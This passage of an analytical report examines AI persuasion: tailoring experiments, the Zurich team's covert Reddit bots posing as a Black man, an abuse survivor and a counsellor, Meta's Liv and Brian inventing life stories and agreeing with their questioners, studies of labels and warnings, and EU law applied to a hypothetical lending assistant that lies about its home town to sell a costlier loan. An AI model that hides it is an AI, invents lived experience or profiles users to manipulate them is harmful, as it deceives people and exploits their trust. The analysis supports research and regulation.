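If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, 1% of users are at each point, and the result is 10,000,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 100,000 people. On a polarized issue with few people in the middle, the share might be half as large, which gives 50,000 people. On an issue most people haven't thought about, the result could easily be more than 100,000.

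This assumes that all ten million have the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Researchers pay participants to discuss politics with a chatbot, but most people who use an ordinary assistant ask about something else.

The effect must also last. In the first of the UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Nobody measured how long the part due to tailoring lasts, so the table applies the same rate of fading to it. The share of users who discuss the issue and the other side's reach are invented numbers that show how the calculation works.

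| Assumptions, each added to those above | Tailoring adds 1 point | Tailoring adds 0.43 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten million users discuss the issue | 100,000 | 43,000 |
| 40% of the effect remains after a month | 40,000 | 17,200 |
| One user in ten discusses the issue | 4,000 | 1,720 |
| Opponents tailor equally well and reach half as many people | 2,000 | 860 |

Two thousand votes can decide a close local election but rarely a national one. Repeating the arguments could raise that number if their effects add up, though Kalla's eight weeks of covert arguments had little effect. People may also be harder to move on candidates than on issues. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, less than half the average shift on issues in the UK.

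*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments where British adults could sign a real petition. AI can therefore influence what people do as well as what they think, but we can't tell from the number of people who cross the middle of an opinion scale how many would act on their new opinion, such as by voting.

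Under the assumptions in the first row, the untailored part of the conversation, which accounts for 8.5 points, would change about 850,000 people's minds. A rule that banned an assistant from using personal profiles to persuade, but still let it argue for one side, would leave most of the assistant's influence intact.

Counter-persuasion is the least certain of the assumptions. Two parties with similar chatbots and audiences would roughly cancel each other out, even if each changed many minds. But a company or government that supplies a country's main assistant may have no opponent with comparable reach to offset its gains.

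## Invented identities on Reddit and in Meta's AI characters

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts on Reddit to test whether language models could change minds in r/ChangeMyView, a community of almost four million users who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some of the accounts claimed to be a Black man, a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. Unlike the participants in the tailoring experiments, the people who argued with these accounts had not agreed to take part in research, and they were not told that software was writing the replies.

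### Three ways of writing a reply

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described the experiment in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models were given only the post. In the personalization condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had changed someone's mind, so that its replies would match the community's style and unwritten rules.

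In every condition, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, used a language model to pick one through a knockout tournament, and posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers say that one of them reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, so the false life stories must have passed that review.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for guessing users' traits. They list non-English phrases and references to cultural events as clues to ethnicity, and regional slang as a clue to location. An assistant could use the same clues to match a user's culture without asking. The instructions also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and added that the model need not worry about their privacy.

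The outcome was the delta, a symbol (∆) that posters award to a reply that has made them reconsider or modify their view.

| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers calculated that the personalized replies did better than about 99% of the community's active users. But the comparison favours the AI because each of its replies was the best of 16, while the human figure includes comments of any quality. The researchers say the AI's speed doesn't explain its advantage. They dropped 583 of their 1,061 posts because the posts had later been deleted. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates are too high.

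Counting deltas has the advantage of measuring behavior rather than questionnaire answers. But the posters had asked for counterarguments, and they could award a delta for a good point on a side issue. Nobody measured their opinions before and after, or asked them again a month later.

The comparison between the AI conditions doesn't depend on the human figure. The personalized rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the generic rate. If the three groups were about the same size, a rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −7 to +10 points, so the experiment can't show whether guessing people's traits helped. The data are consistent with a small benefit, like the one from user profiles in the UK experiments.

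The community-aligned replies did worse than the generic ones (p ≈ .04 in a rough test). This condition comes closest to cultural matching, because the researchers tried to make the model write as the community does. But the result is weak evidence against matching, because the generic replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the difference may be due to the models rather than the style.

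### Who the accounts claimed to be

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints several of the comments. Under a post about sexual violence against men, one account posed as a man who was abused at 15 by an older woman. Another, writing "as a Black man," criticized Black Lives Matter and said that being Black was a good topic for playing the victim. A third cited its supposed work at a domestic violence shelter in an argument about men and women.

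In these examples, the identity suits the topic but may or may not have suited the reader. A Black man who criticizes Black Lives Matter seems to be speaking against his own side, so a White reader might find him more credible than a White man who made the same point. An invented identity can therefore help persuade people outside the claimed group, which cultural matching can't do.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, studied 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. They used a language model to classify the comments and checked samples of its work. In 42.9% of the comments, the account claimed an identity in the first person, which could be a job or an experience as well as a race, gender or nationality. About 65% appealed to personal experience, but only 4% to formal credentials. Earlier studies found that most human counterarguments in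 the same community contained no claim to authority of any kind, though Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare humans and AI within the same discussions.

They also report that 46.1% of the comments "targeted" an identity. That figure probably overstates how many comments were tailored to the reader. Their published examples of targeting include mentions of "teenagers" and "American tourists" in comments about those groups, and the reader may have belonged to neither.

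None of this shows whether the invented identities made the accounts more persuasive. The researchers never assigned identity as a condition. The models adopted one when it seemed useful, probably more often on some topics than on others, so a higher delta rate for those comments could reflect the topic. The released archive also doesn't record which condition a comment came from. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to show people the same reply with and without the words "as a Black man". To learn whether it matters that the claimed identity matches the reader's, they would also have to know who the readers were.

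### The objections and the withdrawn paper

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the experiment. The moderators told the community on 26 April in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Their rules ban undisclosed AI, and they would have refused permission if asked. They objected that the researchers had profiled people who had not agreed to it, and had harmed both individuals and the community, which regards itself as "a decidedly human space". They also said that the ethics commission had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalized ones without consulting it again.

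In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator told Retraction Watch that the false identities broke a separate Reddit rule against deceptive impersonation. The bots had said "I am a black man" when that was "manifestly untrue".

The researchers replied that people in this forum ask for counterarguments, that the topic was important, and that announcing the AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, but this only partly answers the researchers, because a copy can't show how an unsuspecting poster reacts. Still, it isn't clear that the deception taught anyone much. In The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney says that the general finding matches earlier laboratory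 results. The title quotes Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers had written that no user raised the suspicion that AI had produced the comments, but Reddit's own systems detected many of the accounts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* cites a spokesperson as saying that Reddit had identified most of them before the researchers came forward.

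The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university says that such advice isn't binding, but the researchers wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university said that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later shifted its position, telling Swissinfo for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were therefore responsible. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling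 of users but had not opened a formal investigation at that point.

By the end of April 2025, the researchers had decided not to publish. They apologized to the community and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The draft still circulates because Retraction Watch saved a copy.

### Liv and Brian

Unlike the Reddit accounts, which concealed that they were AI, Meta's AI characters on Facebook and Instagram were openly labelled, but the company still ran into trouble. Meta introduced a set of AI profiles in September 2023 and removed most of them by the summer of 2024, according to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*. The few that remained went almost unnoticed. People went looking for them around the turn of 2025, after a Meta executive told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms "kind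 of in the same way that accounts do".

One of Meta's AI characters was Liv, whose profile read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". The profile also carried the label "AI managed by Meta", and the pictures of Liv's supposed children had a small watermark identifying them as AI-generated (Morrow, 2025, *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*).

*Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv how it celebrated its African American heritage. The reply, which appears in Althouse's *I talked to Meta’s Black AI character. Here’s what she told me* (2025), mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and a mother famous for her fried chicken and collard greens. When Attiah asked who had built it, Liv said ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man.

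According to Edge Media Network's *Meta's AI Chatbots, Now Being Deleted, Included a 'Black Queer Momma'*, Liv also described itself differently to different people. When asked why, it generated the explanation that it guessed a user's race from their language and switched between a "neutral" mode, meaning white, and a "diverse" one.

That explanation isn't reliable evidence about Meta, because a language model doesn't normally have access to a record of who built it or why. It generates a plausible answer, as Liv did about the fried chicken. Attiah said in an NPR interview carried by KUCB (2025) that she didn't take Liv's statements at face value. If the conversations are authentic, they show how the character behaved, including that it described itself differently to different people, but they don't show that Meta had programmed it to sort users by race.

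"Grandpa Brian" shows more clearly how such stories arise, because Morrow, a CNN reporter, kept asking questions. Brian introduced itself as an African American retired entrepreneur, born in Harlem in 1938 to Caribbean immigrant parents. It first said of its origins that its creators had interviewed 100 retirees through a nonprofit called Seniors Share Wisdom. The character was supposedly based on a real Brian, who had died, and on the wisdom of the other 99. The real Brian's daughter had supposedly advised Meta.

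The nonprofit doesn't exist, and neither did the Brian of the biography or the daughter. When Morrow pressed, Brian called the biography "entirely fictionalized", though supposedly still a composite of real African American elders' lives. Brian had earlier mentioned "African American lead developers", but now described a team led by an Indian American, with an African American consultant "like my daughter".

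Morrow then asked whether Meta had created Brian to drive profit. Brian agreed and compared its grandfatherly love to the tactics of cult leaders. This answer is no better as evidence than Brian's claim about the nonprofit, because a model that tends to agree with its user would probably confess after questions like these whatever Meta's motives were. Brian also said it debuted in 2020, three years before Meta introduced the profiles, and claimed to have spent two years deceiving people, which doesn't fit either date.

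The invented story of how Brian was designed may be more misleading than the invented childhood. Anyone who has read the AI label can work out that Brian didn't grow up in Harlem, but the label gives them no reason to doubt that 100 retirees helped design the character. The claim is also plausible, since Black men and women really did help design ALEX.

Meta began deleting the accounts on 3 January 2025, within days of the renewed attention. A spokesperson told Morrow that the accounts were part of an early experiment, and that Meta was removing them because a bug stopped people from blocking them. The bug does not explain why Liv had that biography. The spokesperson did not respond when Morrow asked whether Brian's story was credible.

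The headline of Attiah's column raises the possibility that this is a new era of "digital blackface", a term for non-Black people presenting themselves as Black online. In the interview, she doubted that hiring more Black creators to make better Black bots would solve the problem, and said she would prefer humans. Nobody has published figures on whether Liv or Brian won more trust than an ordinary chatbot, so the episode provides evidence about how people judge such characters but hardly any about their influence.

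### Characters for national markets

Meta continued to develop characters for its chatbots. In September 2025, Business Insider's *Meta is paying contractors up to $55 an hour* (2025) described at least four job listings for people in the United States who would work on these characters with locals in India, Indonesia and Mexico. Applicants had to be fluent in Hindi, Indonesian, Spanish or Portuguese. Entrepreneur India's *Meta’s Latest India Push* presented the Hindi work as a way to make the chatbots more intuitive for people in one of Meta's largest markets.

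Job listings show what a company plans, and these reports don't cover which characters it later released or what life stories it gave them. Writers who know the country could avoid a caricature like Liv's list of dishes and holidays. They could also make a character more useful than the Llama chatbot that Latin American participants found ignorant of their countries. But if the character claims to have grown up in Jaipur, the writers' knowledge would also make that childhood harder to recognize as false.

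### A mayor's voice and a troll farm

In October 2023, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, told reporters about automated calls that used a computer-generated version of his voice to address residents in languages he doesn't speak, such as Mandarin and Yiddish. The calls advertised city hiring events and did not disclose that the voice was made with AI. Adams said people had stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin.

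The mayor was a real person, and hearing about a jobs fair in one's own language is useful. Only the connection implied by his seeming to speak Mandarin was false. A human interpreter could have passed on the same information without giving him a reputation for speaking the language.

People can also do this without AI. *Black trolls matter* (Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues, 2022) analysed 5.2 million tweets from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian government-funded "troll farm" in St Petersburg. Before, during and after the 2016 US elections, the agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as American conservatives, liberals and Black activists. People controlled some of the accounts and software controlled others. The study measured engagement by counting each tweet's retweets, likes and replies. Posing as a Black activist predicted engagement better than any other factor examined, "by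 far". Researchers had previously grouped those accounts with other left-wing ones, which hid this effect.

This is the best evidence here that a false group identity can attract an audience, but it falls well short of showing persuasion. A reply can be an insult, and a like doesn't show whether the person who liked the post was Black or changed their mind. The accounts also posted about different subjects, which may explain some of the engagement. Posts about police violence, for example, might have spread widely from any account.

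Freelon and colleagues argue that when people misrepresent who they are, they imply that their messages would lose their effect without the deception. This is easy to believe of a troll farm, since few Americans would knowingly retweet a Russian agency on race relations. It may be less true of a debate, because the Americans who argued with the "Chinese" chatbot shifted towards its position even though they knew its supposed origin.

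### Three separate wrongs

Critics of these cases often object to three different practices without distinguishing them: hiding that the speaker is an AI, inventing lived experience, and using traits inferred about the reader.

| Case | Hid the AI | Invented a life or skill | Used inferred traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit accounts | Yes | Often | In one condition of three |
| Liv and Brian | No | Yes | Not established |
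| New York calls | Yes | A language skill | Not established |
| Russian accounts | Some were automated | Yes | Aimed at groups |

Hiding that a commenter is an AI is wrong even if everything it writes is true. Someone who writes a careful reply to a stranger on r/ChangeMyView believes they are giving their time to a person, and might not give it to a program. They might also want to discount a fluent argument if they knew that software had picked it from 16 drafts. The generic condition wronged people in this way too, although it used no profiling.

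The usual defence is that an argument's strength depends on its reasons, not on who makes it. One reader commented under Retraction Watch's article that the effect came from the words, and that everybody on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. This is fair for some comments. The researchers illustrate the forum with a debate over whether teachers of scarce subjects should earn more. One reply warns that the English teacher will resent the physics teacher, and a reader can weigh that warning without knowing who wrote it.

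The account of abuse at 15 is different because, like the invented cancer survivor's story, it carries weight only if it happened to the speaker. People make up such stories too, but they have to invent each one, whereas the Reddit software could produce one for every thread. An AI label removes only part of the problem. Liv had one, but its replies still described a mother's cooking as if it were real. Jaidka and Ahmed likewise conclude that disclosure rules are not enough and that auditors also need to examine how AI systems establish credibility.

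Using people's inferred traits wrongs them even when the speaker is openly an AI and says nothing false. The posters on r/ChangeMyView had written about their lives in public over years, but they were writing to other people. The software used up to 100 of each poster's posts and comments to guess their ethnicity and politics, to help change their mind. The posters lost the same privacy whether or not the guesses were right or helped persuade them.

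A developer can avoid any one of these wrongs and still commit the others. Oh and colleagues' chatbot did not search anyone's old posts, but it still invented a life story. An assistant labelled as AI, with no life story, could profile its users as thoroughly as the Reddit software did. Most of the Reddit comments claimed no identity, but their readers still didn't know they were arguing with a machine.

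## Whether labels and warnings reduce persuasion

A notice on each of the Zurich team's replies would have told people on r/ChangeMyView that they were arguing with software. Lawmakers and companies propose this kind of disclosure more often than any other remedy, and some laws already require it, but it may not make people harder to persuade. Researchers have tested whether AI labels, warnings about targeting, and tools that help people check what they read reduce persuasion.

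### "This is an AI"

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some participants that the message came from an "expert AI model", told others that it came from a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

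Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was significant, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

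Gallegos and colleagues argue that comparing the AI label with no label matters most for policy, because human-written text would normally stay unlabelled. The confidence interval for this comparison makes it unlikely that the AI label cut persuasion by more than about 18%. But 31% of people who saw no label already assumed that an AI had written the text, so the label gave new information to only about two thirds of readers. Among those readers, the reduction could be as large as 28%. The wording may also have mattered, since "expert AI model" partly praises the source, and a plain "AI-generated" label might reduce persuasion more.

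These participants read a single page of text. In conversation, an AI label might even increase persuasion, judging by experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said this was because AI had no real opinions or its position was hard-coded.

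In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) also expected a chatbot to be more persuasive when labelled as an AI, but they found the reverse. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot introduced as either an AI or a human. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 with the AI label and 13 with the human label. Those told it was an AI found it less neutral, and there was no clear sign that they argued back less.

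Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, roughly a third of the group, who doubted that their "human" partner was human. Such sceptics may also be harder to persuade. By a rough calculation, the gap between the labels would shrink from 6 points to 4 if those 87 had changed their views only as much as the AI group did, and to less than 2 if they had not changed them at all. The exclusions could therefore explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

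In a similar experiment, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. Introducing the chatbot as an "expert" rather than as an AI made no significant difference to how far their confidence in that belief fell. The article reports a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of no effect, but this compares a simple model with one that has six extra terms, and works out at a factor of about 9 per term.

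The topics may explain part of this disagreement. Few people have strong views about when to exercise, but someone with strong views about a pandemic may care a great deal who is contradicting them. Ballot and colleagues also suspect that people have grown warier of chatbots. A larger body of older research suggests little difference on average between AI and human communicators. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which the two were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, although AI was worse at changing intentions.

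All three conversation experiments compared an AI with a supposed human, so they didn't directly measure the effect of adding an honest label to an AI. Someone who opens a culturally matched assistant on their phone already knows it is software, so an AI label gives them almost no new information. The label adds more where people would otherwise assume they are talking to a person, as on Reddit.

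### "This was tailored to you"

A warning about tailoring gives users information they are less likely to have already. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested such a warning in three experiments with real political ads from Facebook, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They recruited people who scored either high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait, and used a language model to find ads whose style suited each group.

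Each participant rated the persuasiveness of fifteen ads on a five-point scale. Ten of the ads suited the participant's personality and five did not. A popup covered five of the suited ads until the participant closed it. In the later experiments, the popup's text began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you", and gave psychological microtargeting as the likely reason.

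| Experiment | Advantage of targeted ads, without popup | Reduction with popup | Share of advantage remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (666 people) | 0.215 | 0.026 | 88% |
| Second (432 people) | 0.149 | 0.033 | 78% |
| Third (669 people) | 0.171 | 0.063 | 63% |

The popup's effect was significant only in the third experiment, and barely so (p = .046). A rough pooling of all three experiments suggests that the popup removed about a quarter of the advantage (p ≈ .03).

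Carrella and colleagues conclude from equivalence tests that the popup warning's effect is too small to matter. But their margin was 0.126 points, or 59% to 85% of the advantage that the popup was supposed to remove, so a warning could cancel most of the benefit of targeting and still count as having no meaningful effect. The data do support the title's more modest claim that warnings fail to *eliminate* the advantage.

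The design may also understate what a warning can do. In the second and third experiments, the instructions told everyone about microtargeting and that the popup would appear on only some of the targeted ads, so participants had reason to be suspicious of ads without it too. But participants only rated how persuasive the ads were, and nobody measured whether their opinions changed. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people took the popup as confirmation that an ad suited them. People could easily take a notice that an assistant "has been adapted to your culture" as a recommendation.

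In the large UK experiments, tailoring messages with personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, so even a warning that removed the whole effect of tailoring would leave most of their influence intact.

Warnings reduce persuasion more when they give people a reason to think that the speaker is against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison, whose strongest warning of partisan bias cut persuasion by 28%, also tested a vaguer notice that AI models can be biased and that their makers try to correct this. Both of their partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the vague notice did. But the chatbot was correcting economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with arguments that most economists think are right. Among people who had firmly held a misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after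 the strongest warning.

### Checking tools and live alerts

Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State tested whether people would use a tool for checking an answer. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

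People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Cultural matching could have a similar effect, since a familiar way of speaking can make a claim feel more trustworthy without adding evidence.

Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two other groups had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer; one group had to click it, and the other could ignore it. The remaining participants had neither the icon nor the button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, so the warning icon alone did not reduce it.

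Where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may already have been more suspicious, so the tool may not have caused their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because the researchers decided who got it. It would be a nuisance in daily use, but an optional one would leave about half of users as exposed as before.

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues tested a more ambitious approach, an interface called DISARM that exposes manipulative tactics during the conversation. In their experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it had instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, the chatbot might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

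After the chatbot's third reply, half the participants saw a notice that it might be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and opened an explanation of the tactic and its possible hidden aim. A summary kept count over the whole conversation.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 in the harmful direction without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. This is by far the largest protective effect of any notice in these experiments. People carried on without resisting in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

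The result depends on information that users and regulators would not normally have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic and hidden aim it would use, and DISARM displayed them. When Smith and colleagues had a language model try to detect manipulation from the text alone, it barely agreed with two human annotators (κ of .01 to .11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (.35 to .49).

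Better detectors might not solve the problem either. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to conversations with 1,035 people and found that the scores did not track how much people's beliefs changed. An alert based on such a score could flag harmless phrases and miss persuasive ones.

The DISARM experiment also included no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people would resist good advice just as much if the interface flagged it by mistake. The experiment on partisan warnings suggests that they might.

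### Knowing the source without rejecting the argument

Suppose an assistant tells a user that importing medicines would lower prices because other countries pay less for the same drugs. The user then learns from a notice that an AI wrote this, or that the company chose the example to suit them. Neither fact makes the claim about prices false or gives the user an argument against it.

The source matters much more when people have to take someone's word for something. A photograph of a flooded street is persuasive because a camera was presumably there, and labeling it as AI-generated removes that reason to believe it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which such labels reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. By the same logic, a label should weaken an invented story about a childhood in Harlem more than an argument about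 drug prices. Gallegos and colleagues likewise expect labels to reduce persuasion more when AI messages are more personal and sound more human.

Labels can still make people more cautious about arguments, especially weak ones. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made health messages less persuasive, though the effect was smaller when the arguments were strong. If that holds generally, it is a point in favour of labels, because they would have the most effect on poorly argued messages, which should persuade people less.

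DISARM may have worked so well because it shows users more than the source of a message. Someone who learns that a chatbot is promoting paid apps, and sees which sentence promotes them, has a specific reason to discount that sentence, whereas an AI label applies equally to every sentence in the conversation.

### What labels are good for anyway

Labels let people decide for themselves whether to spend time arguing with a machine and whether to confide in it. People can defend labels for that reason even if labels don't reduce persuasion.

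If a label names the company behind an assistant, journalists and regulators also know whom to hold responsible. Karen Attiah asked Liv who had built it, but its answer was worthless as evidence. A reliable notice saying who designed the persona and why would have been more useful.

Labels may also reduce persuasion by prompting users to leave the conversation, an effect these experiments could not detect. Participants in the DISARM experiment had to send at least seven messages, whereas ordinary users can leave at any time. If a fifth of users left after reading a label and the rest were as easy to persuade as before, the assistant would lose a fifth of its influence, but an experiment with compulsory conversations would show no effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison found slight evidence that labels could drive users away, as people who read their strongest warning were less willing to have such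 a conversation again (d = −0.20).

People also stop noticing warnings that they see all the time. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that warns people about manipulation while implying that it is safe to keep talking. They cite research in which disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. That pressure might be stronger if the adviser seems to belong to their own community, though nobody has tested this with an AI. A company therefore shouldn't present its label as evidence that users are protected, though these problems don't justify hiding what an assistant is.

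### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test a label on a culturally matched assistant. The study of "American" and "Chinese" chatbots tested an origin label without cultural matching. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a closer parallel, experiments with messages matched to people's personalities. People rated these messages about as persuasive whether or not they knew that an AI had written them. This result may not extend to cultural matching, and the ratings don't show whether the messages changed people's minds.

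A good test would recruit people from two cultural groups and build an assistant for each group, with its own name, accent and stated background but the same instructions about what to argue. Researchers would randomly assign each person to either assistant. Because each assistant would be the matched one for half of the participants, researchers would not mistake the effect of a better voice or a more likeable persona for an effect of matching, as they could in the trial of ALEX.

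The researchers would then show some participants no notice, some a plain AI label, and some a statement that the company had chosen the assistant's name and accent to make it resemble them. The assistant should give good advice on some questions and bad advice on others, since a useful label would make people reject more of the bad advice without rejecting the good. Participants should be free to leave. The researchers should record when they do, what they reveal about themselves, and how their opinions change compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

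Such an experiment would have to be large because it would mainly measure how much a label reduces the benefit of matching, which is probably small already. Suppose opinion changes have a standard deviation of about 16 points, as in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, and matching adds 2 points to the average change. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a label that removes this benefit completely, researchers would need about 8,400 people in total across the groups with and without that label. If the label removed only half of the benefit, they would need about 34,000. The UK experiments on political persuasion had more than twice that many.

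## Legal rules and design limits applied to a matched assistant

Suppose Salma has moved from Fez to a city in the EU and needs to borrow €5,000. She writes to a lender's AI assistant in a mix of the local language and Moroccan Arabic. From her name and her writing, the assistant infers that she is a recent immigrant. It switches to her dialect, tells her it grew up in Fez too, and recommends a three-year loan at 20% interest, although she would qualify for one at 8%. With monthly repayments, the recommended loan costs her about €1,050 more.

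Different rules apply to the false home town, the guess about her origins and the way the lender sells the loan, and no single law covers the whole conversation.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain what an authority would have to show to establish a breach.

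The claim about Fez probably counts as a deceptive technique, since it is false information that could influence what Salma does. The lender need not have planned it, because the European Commission's guidelines also cover techniques that a system learns in training to improve its performance. An incidental false statement may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. The dialect is harder to classify. Speaking it deceives nobody, but it could be part of what the Commission calls personalised manipulation, in which a system uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages.

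The technique must also substantially reduce Salma's ability to make an informed decision, and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. This is fairly easy to argue if the assistant hides the 8% loan, but much harder from the home town alone. Suppose 30% of customers take the expensive loan from a plain assistant and 33% take it from a matched one. About one in eleven of the matched assistant's buyers then took the loan because of the matching, and nobody can tell which ones. The Commission doesn't require proof for each customer, only a plausible link and sufficient evidence that the technique is likely to have this effect. The lender's own comparison of the two assistants, if it ran one, would be the best evidence.

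Finally, the harm must be significant. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. An extra €1,050 might be an annoyance to a surgeon but more than a month's rent to Salma. If 10,000 customers lose that much, the lender gains €10.5 million. But the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be significant, so a lender that overcharges many people by a little could stay below the threshold. The experiments on matching and tailoring suggest that we should mostly expect small effects on many people.

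### Exploiting an immigrant's situation

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The article doesn't mention ethnicity or religion, but Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, gives ethnic and religious minorities as examples, along with people in extreme poverty. The Commission adds that migration status and heavy debt can count even when they are temporary.

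The Commission gives an example close to Salma's case, in which an algorithm targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people who live in poor postcodes and are in a dire financial situation. Under the guidelines, authorities should also consider proxies for ethnic origin, so the lender can't avoid the ban simply by sorting customers by name or language.

Still, coming from Morocco is not a weakness in itself, so an authority would need to identify something in Salma's position that the assistant used against her. Perhaps she doesn't know what loans normally cost in her new country, or believes that no other lender will accept her. If the assistant noticed this and told her that people from Fez rarely get a better offer, Article 5(1)(b) would fit well. If it only spoke her dialect and recommended a bad loan, the case would be weaker. Her homesickness wouldn't strengthen the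 case, because the Commission says that loneliness can affect anyone and so falls outside this ban, though exploiting it may break Article 5(1)(a).

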